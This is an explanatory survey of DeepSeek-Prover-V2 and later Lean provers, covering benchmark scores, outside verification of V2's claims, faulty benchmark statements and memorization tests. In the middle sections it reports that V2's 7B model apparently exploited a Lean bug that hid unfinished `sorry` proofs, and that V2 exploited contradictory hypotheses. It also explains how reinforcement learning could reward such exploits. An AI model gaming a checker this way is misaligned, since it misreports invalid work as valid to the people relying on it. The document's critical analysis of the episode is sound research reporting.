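On PutnamBench, the 32B model solved 43 problems with 32 attempts per problem, about twice as many as DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Self-correction added 14, and with 184 attempts the total was 86. In April 2026, *Compile to Compress* reported that a prover of similar size, built on Goedel-Prover-V2, solved 110.

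Agent systems score much higher. In these systems, a program calls one or more models many times, runs Lean between calls and keeps partial results. Many of them split theorems into lemmas while working on a test problem, whereas V2 used its separate decomposition pipeline only for training. The table lists single provers first, then systems that rely on repeated revision or several components. PutnamBench grew from 658 to 672 problems over this period.

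| System | Date | How it worked | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B | April 2025 | 1,024 separate proofs | 47 (corrected) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | August 2025 | 184 attempts with self-correction | 86 |
| Goedel-Expert, about 32B | April 2026 | Prover with feedback from Lean | 110 |
| Seed-Prover | July 2025 | Repeated refinement | 331 |
| Hilbert | September 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro with Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 462 |
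| Goedel-Architect | June 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a plan of lemmas | 508 |
| Aleph Prover | August 2026 | Agent with up to $1,000 or more per problem | 672 |

*Goedel-Architect* (2026) illustrates how much the surrounding system matters. Its system uses an open-weight general-purpose model to write a "blueprint", a plan of the lemmas a proof needs, and revises the plan when some of them fail. The system proved 200 problems with its first blueprints and a total of 508 after 16 rounds of revision, using the same model throughout. The paper calls this pass@1 because each problem gets one blueprint, however often the system revises it.

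Aleph Prover, which Logical Intelligence built mainly to verify software, solved 637 problems by December 2025, 668 by January 2026 and all 672 by August 25. The company limited spending to $100 per problem at first, then $300 and $1,000 for those that remained, and another $500 for the last few. Problems cost about $74 on average and $1,469 at most. A successful proof took an average of six hours and 2,538 calls to Lean, and the longest had 7,598 lines. The system also corrected 28 faulty statements.

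*Numina Fuse* (Asher, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites leaderboard data showing that, by September 30, 2026, four systems had solved all 672 PutnamBench problems when given the answers: Aleph, Humanfia, Forall and a system from NEAR AI that runs on DeepSeek V4. A fifth, Midas Prover, solved them all without the answers, a harder task than the one V2 faced.

The highest miniF2F score in Jiang and colleagues' survey is Seed-Prover's 99.6%, or 243 of 244 problems, from July 2025. Hilbert follows with 99.2%. Among the survey's provers without a larger system around them, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B scores highest, at 92.6% with self-correction and 1,024 attempts. Jiang and colleagues warn against treating their list as a ranking because the entries differ in problem statements, Lean versions and budgets.

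Agent systems do not always use more computation than repeated sampling. *MechMath* (2026) describes one that solved 242 of the miniF2F test problems. Leaving out the easy ones, it needed an average of 58 model calls and 549,000 tokens per solved problem, about 1% of what V2 writes in a full run of 8,192 attempts. (A token from one model may cost much more than a token from another, so this is only a rough comparison.)

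Specialized provers have also lost much of their advantage. Asher and colleagues gave seven general-purpose models one attempt at each of 52 lemmas from Lean projects. With access to Lean and search tools, each model proved between 45 and 52. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the cheapest, at about four cents per solved lemma.

With miniF2F and PutnamBench nearly or completely solved, researchers have started building harder tests. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) introduces a version of miniF2F with altered statements. In *LEAP*, Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote a new set of olympiad-style problems. General-purpose models solved fewer than 10% of them in one try. Their agent system raised that to 70%, compared with 48% for a specialized system at olympiad gold-medal level.

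## What outside checks of the V2 results found

Ren and colleagues reported that the two V2 models together solved 62 PutnamBench problems, 49 by the larger model and another 13 by the 7B model alone. They printed two of the 7B model's solutions as examples of its new skill. DeepSeek released V2 on April 30, 2025, and within a day users of the Lean community's online forum had shown that neither example was a valid proof.

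### Two examples with the main step missing

The first example comes from the 2005 Putnam contest. An n × n matrix has only 1 and −1 as entries, and its rows are orthogonal. The task is to show that if a rows and b columns meet only in 1s, then ab ≤ n. The printed proof restates this as an inequality between cardinal numbers (sizes of sets), uses a tactic that searches Mathlib for a suitable theorem to prove it, and translates the result back. The proof never uses the orthogonality of the rows. Without that condition the claim is false, because in a matrix of all 1s both a and b can equal n. The second example is a 2007 problem about counting pairs of polynomials. Its proof repeats the claim inside itself several times and leaves the innermost copy to the same search tactic.

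When such a search finds nothing, Lean fills the gap with `sorry` and should warn that the theorem is unfinished. Lean 4.9.0, the 2024 version that DeepSeek used, had a bug that could suppress this warning and any errors. Lean then dropped the theorem without sending it to the kernel, and a checker that looked only for errors and warnings counted the proof as a success. V1.5's first author, Huajian Xin, wrote in the forum thread on Ren and colleagues' results that V1.5's checker had relied on such messages and that V2's should work the same way. He added that he had not seen the search tactic in any of V1.5's proofs.

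### A bug in Lean or careless checking?

Jason Rute, a researcher in machine theorem proving, first described the episode as an AI agent "finding and exploiting a bug in Lean". The mathematician Patrick Massot objected that the kernel had worked correctly, and mainly blamed a pipeline that "simply doesn't check the Lean kernel accepts the proof". Rute replied that hardly any Lean users check their proofs separately, but later conceded that he had been too sensationalist.

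Thomas Zhu, another forum user, at first blamed the program that passes proofs to Lean. The next day he reproduced the fault in an ordinary Lean 4.9.0 project without that program and took back much of what he had written. The bug was therefore in Lean's front end, the software that reads a file and reports the results. DeepSeek could have caught it easily. Rute (2025) pointed out in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* that checking which axioms the theorem depends on would have produced an error message that no such theorem existed. Reading the two examples would also have revealed the problem, which is how a forum user noticed it.

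It is less clear whether the model had learned to exploit the fault. Zhu at first thought its use of the fault was a coincidence. He changed his mind after finding that the cardinality functions Ren and colleagues had singled out as a new skill helped trigger the fault, and that the 7B model had introduced them "completely out of the blue". Rute wondered why the model didn't then use the trick everywhere, since the trick could "prove" anything. Another user suggested that training had not gone on long enough.

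The training methods make Zhu's later view plausible. Expert iteration adds every accepted proof to the training data, and GRPO rewards an accepted proof most when the other attempts at the problem fail. A false proof that is the only one accepted in a group of 32 gets an advantage of about +5.57, the same as a correct proof would, so training could reinforce use of the fault without any intent to deceive. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) counts at least three proofs that relied on the fault, the two printed examples and one for miniF2F, and warns that provers trained with reinforcement learning will exploit any such loophole that increases their reward.

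### Which results survived

DeepSeek published V2's proofs for 439 miniF2F problems, 217 in the test set and 222 in the validation set, and several outsiders checked them. The most thorough check used SafeVerify, a tool that compares each compiled proof with the statement it should prove and rejects proofs that use axioms beyond Lean's usual three. Its author, who posts as GasStationManager, adapted it to Lean 4.9.0 for the check. SafeVerify rejected one proof and could not finish checking another, which later passed on a machine with more memory.

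The rejected proof was in the validation set. It concerned non-negative numbers whose product is 1, and it left unproved the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means on which the argument rested. All 217 test proofs passed, so the 88.9% score stands as a count of valid proofs. (Many of them depend on the old version of Lean. When another user tried the published proofs on version 4.19.0, 73 failed, mostly because Mathlib had renamed theorems.)

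The PutnamBench results took longer to check because DeepSeek had not published those proofs. Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at Epoch AI, wrote that the forum discussion "suggests the PutnamBench proofs are nonsense" (InfoQ, 2025). Rute expected the headline figure of 49 to hold up, since the known bad PutnamBench proofs came from the 7B model and the 49 came from the 671B model. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gave a talk in Oxford on May 6. His slide gave the number as "about 40", and he told the audience that official confirmation was still pending.

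On June 3, George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, reported that all 49 proofs had passed SafeVerify. He had also compared the formal statements with the original problems and found that two contained errors that made them much too easy. He sent DeepSeek the corrected statements, and the count became 47 of 657. He still called V2 a "step change" and found its proofs much more complex than those in earlier submissions. On the day of the release, Floris van Doorn, a mathematician and Lean user, had similarly observed that some earlier provers seemed to have learned little more than which two facts to give `nlinarith`.

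Glazer's suspicion was thus right about the printed examples but wrong about the headline result. The joint total of 62 did not survive.

Ren and colleagues revised their paper in July 2025. According to forum posts from August 4, they acknowledge in the revision that the 7B model used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems, and say that the 671B model's outputs do not show this behavior. A later summary of the paper gives the corrected count of 47. DeepSeek also removed the bad miniF2F proof from its published files and lowered the validation result for the algebra exercises outside MATH from 18 of 18 to 17 of 18.

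That last change does not show that the 671B model wrote the bad proof, although GasStationManager took it as a sign that the model had done so after all. Ren and colleagues credited only two of the validation results to the finished 671B model, and the bad proof is not one of them, so it probably came from the 7B prover used during training. If so, the faulty checker was already accepting false proofs while DeepSeek was building V2's training data.

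### Errors in the miniF2F statements

None of these checks could show that a formal statement matched the original problem. Zhu found a mismatch in the miniF2F test set. The original problem is to find (⁴√11)^(6x+2), given that (⁴√11)^(3x−3) = 1/5. In the Lean version, the exponent 1/4 was a division of whole numbers, which Lean rounds down to 0. The fourth root of 11 therefore became 1, and the hypothesis became 1 = 1/5, a contradiction that V2's proof used.

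Without credit for this problem, V2's score would be 216 of 244, or 88.5%. The correct version is also easy, and V2 would very likely have solved it. Squaring (⁴√11)^(3x−3) = 1/5 gives (⁴√11)^(6x−6) = 1/25, and multiplying by (⁴√11)⁸ = 121 gives the answer, 121/25. DeepSeek had used the Kimina-Prover team's revision of miniF2F, and that team corrected the statement the same day.

DeepSeek had itself found three other faulty statements, one of them in the test set. One of the three was meant to state that the first n odd numbers add up to n². Because a pair of brackets was missing, it added 1 once at the end instead of to every term, so for n = 3 the statement became 7 = 9. No prover could have proved it, so errors can lower a score as well as raise it. Rute suspected that false statements outnumbered those with contradictory hypotheses.

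V1.5 and V2 were tested on different revisions of miniF2F, but Ospanov and colleagues have since run V1.5 and the 7B version of V2 on the same revisions. They corrected more than 300 Lean statements across both halves of miniF2F, including 16 that were unprovable, and produced two new versions. One keeps the answers in the statements. The other restores the original wording of the IMO and AMC problems, including multiple-choice options, and withholds answers that the contestant had to find.

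Their test covered the whole route from English to proof. A translation model had up to 128 attempts to put each problem into Lean, and each prover then had 32 attempts at the result. Under lenient scoring, any accepted proof counted. Strict scoring gave no credit for a statement much simpler than the original contest problem. These are the test-set results with the better of two translation models:

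| Version of miniF2F | V1.5, lenient | V2-7B, lenient | V1.5, strict | V2-7B, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.2% | 69.7% | 24.2% | 40.2% |
| Corrected, answers given | 43.9% | 63.5% | 41.8% | 60.2% |
| Corrected, contest wording | 40.6% | 55.7% | 38.1% | 52.5% |

The small V2 beats V1.5 by at least 14 points in every row, so its advantage does not depend on the choice of revision. Part of that advantage seems to come from oversimplified problems. With lenient scoring, correcting the statements while keeping the answers cuts V2's lead from 27.5 points to 19.6. Ospanov and colleagues did not test the 671B model this way, so it is unknown how much of the difference between 63.5% and 88.9% comes from the revisions.

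Comparisons with other provers have the same problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list five widely used versions of miniF2F and note that papers often fail to say which one they used. Rute considered the AI company Harmonic's version the cleanest, but Harmonic moved problems between the validation and test sets, so nobody else uses it. Rute begged DeepSeek not to add another version without some consensus. Another forum user made one within five hours by combining Harmonic's statements with the original split.

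### ProverBench

DeepSeek released its own benchmark, ProverBench, with V2. Of its 325 problems, 310 come from textbooks and tutorials and 15 from the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests. Calculus is the largest group, with 90 problems. With 512 attempts per problem, the 671B model solved 59.1% of the whole set and 6 of the 15 AIME problems, while the 7B model solved 51.7% of the set and one AIME problem.

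Forum users began finding errors within hours. Rute (2025), in *ProverBench*, started with the first elementary algebra problem, which is false even in its English statement. The problem takes a polynomial P of degree n, where P(i) is the remainder when i is divided by 2 for i = 0, 1, …, n, and claims that P(n + 1) = 0 when n is odd. But for n = 1, the polynomial is P(x) = x, so P(2) = 2. Niels Voss checked three number theory problems and found mistakes in all of them. One statement about prime numbers did not account for the prime 2.

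More seriously, about a third of the files declare axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. In one exercise, a particular linear function T satisfies T(1, 0) = 3, but the file declares as an axiom that every linear function does. The zero function does not, so the axioms are inconsistent and any statement follows from them. Some of the other axioms are less harmful. They come from exercises with several parts, where the answer to part (a) is assumed in part (b).

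Ammanamanchi and colleagues later found another false problem, about the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. With u = y − 2x, the equation becomes u² − 3x² = 1, whose solutions satisfy u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ for suitable n. ProverBench swaps u and x, and the Lean version also omits the definition of u.

It is unclear how many of V2's successes depend on such errors, and some of its failures must be on false statements. The 59.1% is therefore a poor measure of V2's ability, though it is a better basis for comparing models on the same files. Rute noted that DeepSeek already had a method of finding false statements and contradictory hypotheses, which it had used to clean V1's training data. He urged the company to apply it to ProverBench and to check every problem by hand. Ammanamanchi and colleagues have since published automatic checkers and corrected dataset snapshots.

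Similar concerns arose with CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems from another team. V2 solved 12 of them with 16 attempts per problem. Rute reported that DeepSeek's revised paper includes a case where V2 exploited contradictory hypotheses in one of the problem statements.

### Finding an answer and proving it

Ren and colleagues concluded that the gap between informal and formal reasoning was "substantially narrowing" by comparing two models that had different tasks. DeepSeek-V3 solved 8 of 15 AIME problems in ordinary language, and V2 solved 6 with formal proofs. DeepSeek-V3 had to find a number, and it was graded on its most common answer among 16 samples, whether or not the argument was sound. V2 received the number and had 512 attempts to prove it correct.

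How much it helps to be given the answer depends on the problem. One miniF2F exercise asks how many positive integers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. A student has to realize that these are the squares of primes and then count the primes up to 31. V2 was given the answer, 11, and its proof had Lean confirm it by computation, which took 17.8 gigabytes of memory on one user's machine. In the 1992 olympiad problem about triples p, q and r, guessing the two solutions is fairly easy, and most of the work is ruling out all others.

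The results of Ospanov and colleagues give a rough estimate of how much withholding answers lowers the score. V2-7B scored about eight points lower on their second corrected version than on their first. That difference probably overstates the effect on the prover, because the second version's contest wording was also harder to translate. Human reviewers accepted 91.0% of the translations for the first version and 75.4% for the second.

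### A test with meaningless names

High scores on old contest problems may also partly reflect memorization, since many solutions are online. Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, tested whether V2 relies on familiar names. The test used the Natural Number Game, a Lean tutorial that builds arithmetic from basic axioms. Li replaced characters in the names of its definitions and theorems with random characters. The prompt supplied all the definitions and earlier theorems, and the models could not use Mathlib or powerful tactics. Li tested V2 and four general-purpose models on 68 problems at six levels of scrambling, with five attempts per problem at each level.

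V2's success rate did not change significantly between levels (p = 0.31). DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, two reasoning models, also did not do significantly worse on scrambled names, but GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. All five models took longer to answer. Li attributes the extra time to more reasoning, but some of it could be because random strings break into more tokens than ordinary words.

The result is evidence that V2 can follow definitions it has not seen under those names, but it does not rule out a small drop in accuracy. Li acknowledges that a model could still recognize arithmetic, because the scrambling leaves its structure intact. Results on an elementary tutorial also don't show whether V2 had seen solutions to the contest problems in miniF2F.

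The recent AIME problems are a more direct but much smaller test of memorization. V2 solved four of the seven problems from 2024 and two of the eight from 2025. DeepSeek-V3's base model was released in December 2024, so it could not have seen the 2025 problems. The two that V2 solved from 2025 were the first problem of one paper and the second of the other, and AIME papers start with their easiest questions. Memorization would produce this drop, but with so few problems, it could easily be due to chance or differences in difficulty.
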